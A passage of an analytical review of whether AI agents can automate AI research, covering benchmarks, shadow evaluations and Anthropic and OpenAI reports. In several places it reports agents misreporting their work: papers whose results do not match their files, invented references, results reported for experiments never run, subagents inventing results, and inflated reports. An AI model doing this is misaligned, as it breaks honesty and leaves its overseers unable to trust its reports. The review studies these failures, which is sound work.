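| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | All training code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | All training code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| Random search | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |

The Opus 4.6 agent's result is best read as a tie with TPE, the best classical method. It trails TPE by only 0.0002, about a tenth of the standard error of the difference, and its average is better than that of CMA-ES. Ferreira and colleagues instead conclude that even this agent falls short of TPE. A tie is still unimpressive, since the agent could change anything in the file, including the architecture and the optimizer, but did no better than a good search over 14 settings.

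When the Qwen agent could change only the 14 hyperparameters, it kept making small changes around the same settings and finished behind random search. Two other methods that used language models ran out of memory in about half of their trials, roughly as often as random search, even though the models could see every earlier failure. TPE ran out of memory in only 11% of its trials.

The hybrid, called Centaur, did best. CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial, and in 30% of trials a language model is given the proposal, the state of the search and recent results, and can change the settings. CMA-ES updates on the result whether or not the model changed them. In one trial, the model changed a proposed batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better. The Opus hybrid's lead over TPE is about twice its standard error, so it's probably real, though three seeds aren't many.

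Giving the language model more control worsened the score. When Qwen3.5-27B chose the settings in 80% of trials, the score was 0.9902, almost no improvement on the starting point. A Qwen model with only 0.8 billion parameters reached 0.9744 when it chose the settings in 10% of trials, nearly matching Opus. However, that score is the best from several ratios of model-chosen trials and comes from only two seeds.

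Chi and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the agents' edits behave like hyperparameter search. The scores alone can't establish that, because an agent could redesign the architecture and happen to match TPE's score. The agents also had no tools. They saw the current code and past results, then wrote a complete new file, so they couldn't inspect a training run or test part of an idea first. Newer agents that can do these things might well outperform TPE.

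### Pushing agents towards bolder changes

Running the loop longer doesn't seem to widen the range of ideas it tries. In a study by He and colleagues, a version of Karpathy's loop ran for 500 rounds on four tasks, and software grouped the edits by purpose. The number of active groups fell by 50–70%, even though the edits kept changing different lines of code. According to He and colleagues, the language models favor changes to the optimizer and learning rate from the start, and keeping whatever improves the score strengthens this tendency.

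By round 300, gains on the metric the agents were optimizing were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as those on related tests. Some of this difference is expected, since training a model on school arithmetic won't necessarily improve its answers to general science questions as much. But agents that keep returning to the same few tricks may be fitting the metric more than improving the model.

One way to get more variety is to give each agent a specialty, such as architecture, data or the optimizer. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* and let all the agents see the shared results. In 1,197 trials on three tasks, the agents improved every starting recipe. Architecture changes made up 157 of the trials (13.1%), which Ning and colleagues offer as a lower bound on how often the agents went beyond adjusting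 numerical settings.

The 13.1% mostly reflects the job assignments. One in ten specialists worked on architecture in the largest task, and one in five in the other two. If every specialist submitted equally often, that split would give about 12.5%. Agents will therefore write architecture changes when told to, but the figure doesn't show that they would choose to on their own.

The largest gain in that study also came partly from making the same computation faster. An agent noticed that a small language model was using a slow method to compute attention and switched it to a faster one. Later agents used the time saved to train the model on more text. The model's score on a set of language tests rose from 0.162 to 0.224 over the whole search. A change that keeps the same learning rule can therefore improve results more than a redesign, especially when training has a fixed time limit.

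### When the task is to invent

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to force agents to invent new methods. Each of its 140 tasks covers one component of a machine-learning system, such as a loss or an optimizer, and the agent may edit only that component. The rules fix settings like the number of training passes and limit model size. Each agent sees working code for at least three strong human methods and gets three tests before it submits its own method.

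On each metric, the worst of the human methods scores 0 and the best scores 50. Lyu and colleagues test each method in at least three settings and combine the results with a geometric mean. The best human methods average 42.6 rather than 50 because different methods win in different settings. Claude Opus 4.6 averages 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9 and GPT-5.4 27.8.

An agent that resubmitted the best human method unchanged would have scored about 42.6, so on average the agents' new methods were worse than code they already had. However, Opus 4.6 beat the human average on optimization and theory (50.1 against 41.3) and on robotics (45.6 against 41.7). The models tested are from early 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

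Lyu and colleagues also told the agents to focus on tuning and engineering instead of inventing a new method. The weaker models scored higher with these instructions, but Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well with either set of instructions. Lyu and colleagues write in their summary that tuning is easier for current agents than invention, but their results support this only for the weaker models.

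Experts who read the submissions found that the agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had seen and presented the result as new. Truly new components were rare, and the agents usually didn't explain why those components should work. GPT-5.4 had the most unusual ideas but tended to exaggerate their novelty, while Opus 4.6 tended toward careful tuning. Giving the agents web search or detailed explanations of the human methods helped only modestly, so a lack of information doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

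Agents fall short in the same way outside model training. In *AlgoTune*, a benchmark of 120 computing problems, an agent made programs run 1.58 times as fast on average but found no new algorithms.

### Isn't human progress mostly tuning too?

This standard is arguably too high, because human researchers also spend most of their time tuning and recombining existing methods. Ning and colleagues say that their agents proposed nothing as structurally novel as the original Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, but hardly any human researcher has proposed anything that novel either.

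The history of the NanoGPT speedrun supports this reply. METR attributes only about 14% of the progress, on a logarithmic scale, to ideas invented for the contest, so agents that steadily recombine existing ideas could make a lot of the kind of progress people make.

This doesn't show that agents now do what researchers do. Other people had to invent the ideas that were imported into the speedrun, and the rare inventions made during the contest can matter far beyond it, as the optimizer Muon did.

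The other problem is that the agents' recombinations in MLS-Bench usually performed worse than the best method the agents had started from. Human recombinations look better partly because we rarely see the failed ones. We also don't know what share of human changes would count as changes to learning, because Chi and colleagues classified no human submissions. If engineers spent four hours on each of the ten repositories, well over half of them might also leave the learning method alone.

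## Where does the agents' research process break down?

Agents can now do almost all of the engineering in a research project. They usually go wrong when deciding how much evidence they need before dropping an idea, and what to do when their results are poor. Tests that give an agent a score to raise mostly don't measure these decisions, so the best evidence about them comes from giving an agent a whole project.

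### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. An agent worked on each question and wrote a paper, which the original researchers reviewed as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer because the original papers aren't public, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

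Ordinary peer review would be a weaker test. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit dozens of AI-written papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

One question was whether a language model's personality can be treated as a position in a space of traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off only when new data differs from the old in a way that makes the predictions worse.

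Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each had \$3,000 for model calls, separate credit for processors, full internet access and six days, including a one-day extension.

The researchers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper got a 1. The reviewers also gave each paper marks out of 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality. The personality paper got a 3 for originality, and the other seven marks were 2 or lower.

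The agents did much better at engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one bug in the harness, but the agents solved all their other technical problems. Before the experiments, 9 of 11 coauthors had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample and that the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way, and one remarked that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a criticism a blind reviewer could not have made. The reviewers are also coauthors of the study, and some of its core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

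Bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, though, because the reviewers' complaints are specific and the agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same ones. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page, which exceeds the conference's limit and is enough for rejection without review.

### Coming up with ideas

Both sets of researchers found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. Originality may be harder for agents than plausibility. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compares several ways of generating research ideas and finds that systems built to carry out whole projects produce the most feasible ideas. But one of these systems, The AI Scientist running on GPT-5.4, also produced the least original ideas.

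An agent can also limit itself by having the same idea repeatedly. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, studied this in 11,000 attempts at MLE-bench, a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions. They looked at the first five ideas in each attempt and noted which kind of model the agent planned to train, such as a decision tree or a neural network for images. They then calculated the entropy of these choices over all the competitions:

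diversity = −Σ p × log₂(p), where p is the share of ideas that use a given kind of model

Agents with more diverse ideas won medals more often, with a correlation of 0.57. On this measure of diversity, an agent that divides its ideas evenly among eight kinds of model scores 3, and one that divides them evenly among sixteen scores 4. The stronger language models also had more diverse ideas, so the correlation alone doesn't show that diversity helps.

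Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on 22 of the competitions with the model DeepSeek R1. They compared the usual instructions, which encouraged varied ideas, with a version that requested similar ones. With the second version, the agent's five ideas covered at most two kinds of model in 70% of competitions, up from 40%. Its medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% under one search method and from 47.0% to 38.6% under another.

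About half of this drop came from two competitions, both on converting written text into its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas kept trying to use a language model called T5, couldn't get it to work and ran out of time. Agents with varied ideas sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other approaches to fall back on. Diversity therefore helped partly by protecting the agents from their own coding failures. Audran-Reiss and colleagues also expect this protection to matter less as agents get better at coding.

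### Choosing what to run

Writing a new version of a training program takes an agent minutes, but running it can take hours, so an agent can propose many more experiments than it can run. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can pick out the promising experiments in advance.

Foster and colleagues' agent builds a tree of programs, each a modified version of an earlier one. At each step, it writes 15 modified versions of the program with the best score so far. A preference model compares these versions in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. The input for each comparison includes the plans and code of both versions, along with earlier programs and their scores. The agent uses comparisons because language models were unreliable at predicting a program's actual score.

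The simpler kind of preference model only reads and reasons, while the other first runs small pilot experiments, which use some of the agent's time. Foster and colleagues tested both on the 20 tasks of *AIRS-Bench*, with 24 hours on one H200 processor per task. A score of 0 is the worst result from any agent, and 1 is the best published result.

| How the agent picks from the 15 versions | Average score |
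|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Preference model that only reads | 0.711 |
| Preference model with pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Perfect selection, using validation scores | 0.748 |
| Perfect selection, using the hidden test scores | 0.759 |

The pilot experiments closed 70% of the gap in validation score between random and perfect selection. Both preference models reached the random agent's 24-hour score in about 15 hours.

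Perfect selection means running all 15 versions, keeping the best, and not counting the time spent on the other 14. Even with this unrealistic advantage, the agent stays about 0.25 short of the published results. Random selection falls 0.316 short, so poor selection accounts for only about a fifth of the shortfall. Most of the rest presumably comes from the quality of the 15 versions. Better selection could help somewhat more than this estimate suggests, because the version with the best score now isn't always the best one to build on. The same fairly small model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote the programs and chose between them, and a stronger model might do both better.

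### Searching from one result to the next

After each experiment, the agent must decide whether to build on the latest result or go back to an earlier one. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six strategies for making this decision on 18 tasks, in areas such as privacy, fairness and learning from little data. All six used GPT-5.4, the same code editor and 100 experiments per run, so differences in the results should come from the strategy.

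The most complex strategy, from The AI Scientist v2, searches a tree of programs in four stages and keeps a journal. It had the highest average score, 0.193. Karpathy's autoresearch, which makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the result improves, scored 0.192. The other four strategies scored much lower. The simple harness in Chen and colleagues' speed contests did similarly well against more elaborate ones.

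These scores measure improvement as a fraction of the metric's whole range, not as a share of the gap. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% therefore scores 0.10, although it closes 25% of the gap to a perfect score. An agent that makes the method worse gets 0.

Autoresearch did best on tasks where many small edits help and got stuck on tasks where few small edits do. Zou and colleagues then built a seventh agent that starts like Autoresearch but explores several branches once it stops improving. It beat the other six, but they designed it after studying how those six behaved, and they call the evidence preliminary.

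Zou and colleagues also found that agents tended to do better when they improved early, moved far from the original code and kept to a few directions. The number of tokens, the running time and the variety of solutions had no significant association with the result. The finding on variety seems to conflict with the MLE-bench experiment, but Zou and colleagues measured variety in the code itself. GPT-5.4 is also much newer than DeepSeek R1, so it may have less need of variety as protection against failed implementations.

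### Giving up after a few small tests

Committing early to an approach works well when every experiment returns a reliable score. In the shadow evaluations, the agents committed early even though they got no feedback on whether their approach was working.

The agent on the personality project planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It settled on the first after five hours, when a quick test gave some positive results, and ignored the other two. The agent on the alarm project considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm was possible.

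Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because the failure of a few signals doesn't show that every signal would fail. He also wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent tried don't work, so the agent's only mistake may have been the conclusion it drew from its experiments.

The agents ran most of these tests on small datasets that were artificial or that they had hand-picked. They started with their most ambitious idea, dropped it after a weak test, and repeated this with each next idea until they were left with their least ambitious one. The weaker agents in the NanoGPT contest also tended to treat one bad result as final.

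Kirgis and colleagues had seen this in pilot runs and tried to prevent it by barring the agents from writing the paper for the first 48 hours. But a second agent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient, and the problem remained.

### Fifteen rounds of bad reviews

Each agent could have a separate copy of the model review its draft. This reviewer saw only the draft, and over fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It noticed many of the faults that the human reviewers later found most serious, including the hand-picked traits in the personality paper, but listed them alongside many minor ones.

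The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than redesigning the experiments or starting again, even though they could have given the original question to a fresh copy of the model. Both agents also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside AI tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

More rounds of criticism and revision would probably not have helped. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which three rounds were often enough and later rounds helped less. It is also unclear whether the AI reviewers can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

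The agents had plenty of money left to try something else. One spent just over a third of its \$3,000 and the other about 41%, although they could check their budgets at any time and their instructions encouraged them to use the remainder. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues think that even several more weeks would not have led to a better approach. That is a guess, but the agent that stopped early was clearly not short of time.

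### What the finished papers contain

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a much larger set of papers from somewhat older models. Its system, ResearchArena, gives an agent a computer-science topic and short guidelines, and the agent does everything from choosing an idea to writing the paper. Three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 topics, producing 117 papers at about \$9 each.

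The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which sees only the manuscript, gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. This fell between its averages for samples of papers that the ICLR conference accepted (5.59) and rejected (5.34) in 2025. The tool barely distinguishes the two groups, since its averages differ by only 0.25 points, whereas human reviewers scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher. When Zhang and colleagues had agents review Claude Code's papers with access to the code and logs, the average dropped by 0.85.

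Zhang and colleagues then checked every paper against its files by hand and concluded that none met the standard of a top conference. The table shows the share of each agent's papers that had each problem.

| Problem | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or methods don't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too limited | 26% | 41% | 82% |
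| Experiments don't match the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

False references include both invented papers and real papers cited with incorrect details. An experiment counts as too limited if, for example, it uses one small dataset when the claim needs several, or a single random seed when results vary by chance.

All three agents often ran limited experiments, but they also failed in different ways. Kimi Code planned about 13 experiments per paper but spent only four hours on the whole project, and it sometimes reported results for experiments it never ran. Codex planned about six and often honestly described its paper as a pilot study, but it had little evidence. The fifteenfold difference between agents in mismatched results suggests that fabrication is avoidable.

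The shadow evaluations support this. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that Opus 4.8 hid or misrepresented results in its papers, and it often dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Agents in Epoch's test did inflate their reports, perhaps because, unlike the agents in the shadow evaluations, they had a numerical score to inflate.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that compute is not the bottleneck. They had Codex redo the eight topics that need a graphics processor, using H100s instead of the older, slower A6000. The average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. If these scores vary about as much as Codex's scores from the Stanford tool, the drop is about one standard error, so it's best treated as no change.

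This is reasonable evidence that faster hardware alone didn't improve Codex's papers, but the claim is too broad. Codex planned the fewest experiments, so it had the least use for extra speed. The paper also reports one H100 in one place and eight in another. Compute clearly matters in searches like Foster and colleagues', where the agent has a score to improve and more candidates than it can run, but it matters much less when the agent can't identify which experiments would answer its question.

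### What a better harness can fix

Changes to the harness can reduce several of these problems. Preference models improve the choice of experiments. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a harness that pairs an agent that writes code with one that suggests ideas on request. The pair did significantly better on MLE-bench than a coding agent alone. The coding agent mostly asked for help after it had a first working submission, and the suggestions helped it when it would otherwise have stalled.

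Checking also helps. In the shadow evaluations, agents that Opus 4.8 assigned to parts of the project invented or misreported results five times. The main agent was told to double-check their work and caught all five cases.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex to find out whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 had caused the failures. Whenever the agent stopped with money and time left, the harness gave it a new review of its draft and restarted it. This kept the agent from stopping early, but it still planned badly. It spent the \$3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It had already used most of the money when it began to test its best candidate on a larger scale, and it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper.

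GPT-5.6 Sol found a real dataset that had changed in the relevant way, while Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But Sol's experiments were again too small, and Kirgis and colleagues found no new contribution in its paper.

After the pilot runs, Claude Fable 5 was asked to redesign the OpenClaw harness. It made sweeping changes based on a single run, much as the research agents had drawn conclusions from too little data, and none of the changes seemed to fix the main problems. With reasoning turned on, the agents produced better literature reviews and clearer writing, but they still settled on an approach too early.

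Harnesses have therefore done least to reduce two problems, small experiments and weak responses to bad results. The evidence that these problems persist across models is stronger for small experiments, which appeared with all five models in these two studies. Only Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the shadow evaluations, and they had only one question in common. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. They also want to test Fable 5 as a researcher, which they couldn't do this time because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

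## What do the AI companies report about their own research?

Anthropic and OpenAI report much larger gains from agents than outside tests have shown. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The companies produced almost all of these figures themselves, often using their own models as judges. Most of the figures measure how much work agents do rather than how much they improve the next model, which is harder to measure.

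### A 52-fold speedup

Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code must pass the same correctness checks as the old. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

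How far ahead Claude is depends on how we measure the speedup. The person's 4x speedup saves 75% of the running time, and Mythos Preview's 52x speedup saves 98%. If we count halvings of the running time instead, the person achieves two and Mythos Preview nearly six. The human estimate covers only one working day, so we don't know what speedup a person would reach in a week.

Anthropic warns against reading 52x as a real-world training speedup, because the number depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. It considers it more informative to compare models with each other and with the human. The test seems to reward mainly systems engineering, so even a very high score is weak evidence that Claude can find a better way for a model to learn.

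### Lines of code and staff estimates

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative, because it can't trace every line that Claude wrote and because other software generated some of the remaining lines. But the figure counts only lines of code, so it can overstate Claude's share of the work. If an engineer spends a morning designing a change and Claude types it in ten minutes, every line counts as Claude's.

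Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

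METR (2026) also reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

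Anthropic uses Claude to judge whether Claude Code sessions succeed. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. The judge could easily miss the agent's errors because both are Claude, and users don't correct mistakes they don't notice.

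Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring research judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each proposal with what the researcher did. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

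The researchers had gone wrong in all 129 cases, so the 64% doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of case were equally common, the model would win about 42% of the comparisons.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which rates different kinds of research work on a scale that Epoch AI developed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the main levels:

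- At AL0, AI plays no part.
- At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.
- At AL5, AI works with no human in the loop, from identifying the problem to deploying the solution.

Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it didn't reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records, and it notes that its own models did the rating.

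Claude may have improved more slowly than the rise from 1% to 26% suggests. If it was already doing most of the work on many tasks under close direction, a modest improvement could have moved them all from AL3 to AL4 within a few months.

The 26% also doesn't convert directly into faster research. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no human time and nothing else changed, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speedup of the whole. Anthropic says it has run into this limit because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it. The 1.35 leaves out any time Claude saves on tasks where it only collaborates.

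Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), citing the news outlet The Defiant, reports that METR, an outside organization, spent 11 weeks on a review inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

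That is a large effect for a whole company, but it's much smaller than 52x, 8x or even 4x. It deserves more weight than those figures because it concerns how fast the models improve and comes from an outside organisation. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor its key metrics.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

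The definition allows for a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Human interns need corrections too, so this doesn't refute the claim, but those tasks are much shorter than a few days.

An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably removed more exploratory research than routine engineering, since it's easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an investigation was worthwhile. The agents' success rate on research as a whole may therefore be lower than the reported rate.

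OpenAI also reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labor. Experiments per person reached a record that month, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown significantly. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

### Nearly half of the shorter tasks

In November OpenAI published a second report with the main title *Research acceleration*. It estimates that between March and October the agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

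The averages combine very different kinds of work. The table includes two figures for technical questions and for building environments, taken from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
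| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. The 25% figure shows that agents still struggle with some engineering, as well as with choosing research ideas. Monitoring a run, by contrast, mostly means noticing familiar problems. An agent that does this well saves people a lot of tedious work but doesn't improve the training method.

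OpenAI cautions that part of the rise could come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If they learned what agents are good at and stopped delegating the rest, the success rate would go up even if the agents hadn't improved. Researchers may instead give better agents harder problems, which would hide some of the improvement.

The agents' working time has grown much faster than the measured pace of progress. Agent-workdays per researcher per day rose from 0.5 in May to 5.7 in October. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch estimates for the period since late 2024. However, the two periods overlap, and the October surge in agent use came too late to affect most of the models in the index.

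### Is OpenAI's chart flat?

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that OpenAI's data contradict the best-known forecasts of AI progress. In September he read the company's chart of performance on real research tasks as flat. In November he argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than either an extrapolation of METR's benchmark results or the scenario *AI 2027* would predict.

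Naam's explanation is that benchmarks need tasks a program can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. He uses little data from Anthropic because it hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

A success rate that doubles in seven months hardly looks flat, but Naam can still be right about the 80% mark. Suppose that success falls along a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve) as tasks get longer, and that three and six hours or so are typical lengths for OpenAI's two groups of tasks. Fitting the curve to the March and October figures gives these rough estimates:

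| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task completed 50% of the time | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Length of task completed 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% row is especially uncertain, because it relies on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data. But it shows how agents could get much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The first row matters more if a researcher can quickly check an agent's work and discard the failures, while the 80% row matters more if the agent will work unsupervised.

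Even the 2.2 hours is far below the benchmark results. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours on METR's tasks, at 50% reliability. The figures are for different companies' models, but such a large gap is good evidence for Naam's view that benchmarks overstate what agents can do alone in real research.

### Why large internal gains are compatible with small outside scores

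Much of the contrast comes from how much the starting code could be improved. Anthropic's test code could still be made 52 times as fast, while METR's agents started from a NanoGPT speedrun record that contestants had spent almost two years improving, and they gained 1–1.5% at best.

Most of the work inside a company doesn't require a better method. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the debugging flag that caused the crashes in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. The work was valuable and had a clear goal, which was to stop the crashes. An agent could do this kind of work every day and still score zero on a test that measures improvement over a strong training algorithm.

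Such problems may also be easier because they arise in systems that the company's staff know well. OpenAI's staff report that agents are especially good at troubleshooting its internal research infrastructure, and one team there has stopped holding office hours for researchers. In an outside test, the agent usually starts with an unfamiliar repository and can't ask anyone how it works.

People inside the companies also choose the tasks and can redirect an agent that goes wrong. The agents in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gave up on their best ideas after weak tests, and nobody was there to stop them. If a researcher can prevent this with a one-sentence instruction, the same agent becomes much more useful, even though its own judgment hasn't improved.

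Budgets also differ greatly. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agents used \$2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile was \$23,000. Ten AI4AI-Bench sessions with Claude Opus 5 at medium effort cost \$166 in total, so \$2,400 would pay for about 145 sessions. But money can't be the main explanation, because METR's speedrun agents could spend up to \$10,000 and still gained very little.

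The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software but can't judge if the* describes eight projects, mostly in biology, from a report by OpenAI and academic partners. The agents could make code run much faster, but across the eight projects they couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct. In one project, they helped combine 15 quality-control tools into a single program, which cut the running time on a large dataset from over 15 hours to 15 minutes. In another, the team checked a rewritten program against the original and found that the two agreed on more than 99.8% of results. This kind of check isn't possible for a new training method, which has no original to compare it with.

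OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labor. According to Infobae, the researchers who pre-trained GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea they named, although models helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one researcher credited the coding agent Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

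## What do these results imply for forecasts of automated AI research?

AI companies report that agents speed up their research, yet the agents seldom supply the central ideas, and they usually score poorly when outsiders ask them to improve a strong method. Someone who looks only at the outside scores might argue like this:

1. To automate AI research, agents have to find better methods than the ones they start from.
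2. Current agents close only a small share of the gap to the best-known methods.
3. What agents can't do now, they won't be able to do soon.
4. So fully automated AI research isn't near.

Owen and Bye accept this argument for current agents. Their best agent produced 15% of SDPO's gain, and they concluded that AI is "far from automating AI R&D". But they think agents are improving exceptionally fast, so they don't treat the result as a forecast.

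### Do agents have to find better methods?

These results bear on forecasts of full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines AI research as automatable when AI can make improvements on its own that are at least as good as those human researchers make for the same money. By this definition, an agent that runs experiments flawlessly but never improves a method has not automated AI research.

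Research can speed up a great deal without full automation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers use their models mainly as assistants, and that the company still seems to be improving them about twice as fast as before. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that AI is speeding up the company's research and notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

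A forecaster can accept every low benchmark score as accurate and still expect faster AI progress next year, because the argument from slow progress applies only to when companies could do without human researchers.

### Do low scores show that agents are behind people?

Most of the scores can't settle this. On AI4AI-Bench, for example, no human expert attempted the tasks, and the optimum may be unreachable.

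SDPO is a better reference point because people found it. The expenditure horizon is better still because it compares agents and people on the same budget. People overtook Claude Opus 4.8 at about \$3,300. But SDPO is a single, unusually successful paper, and METR warns that the expenditure horizon will be unrepresentatively short if the developer has already trained its model on the problem.

Still, agents are probably behind. They fell short in both of these comparisons, and in the studies where they beat researchers, the researchers had much less chance to test their ideas.

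### From a score to a date

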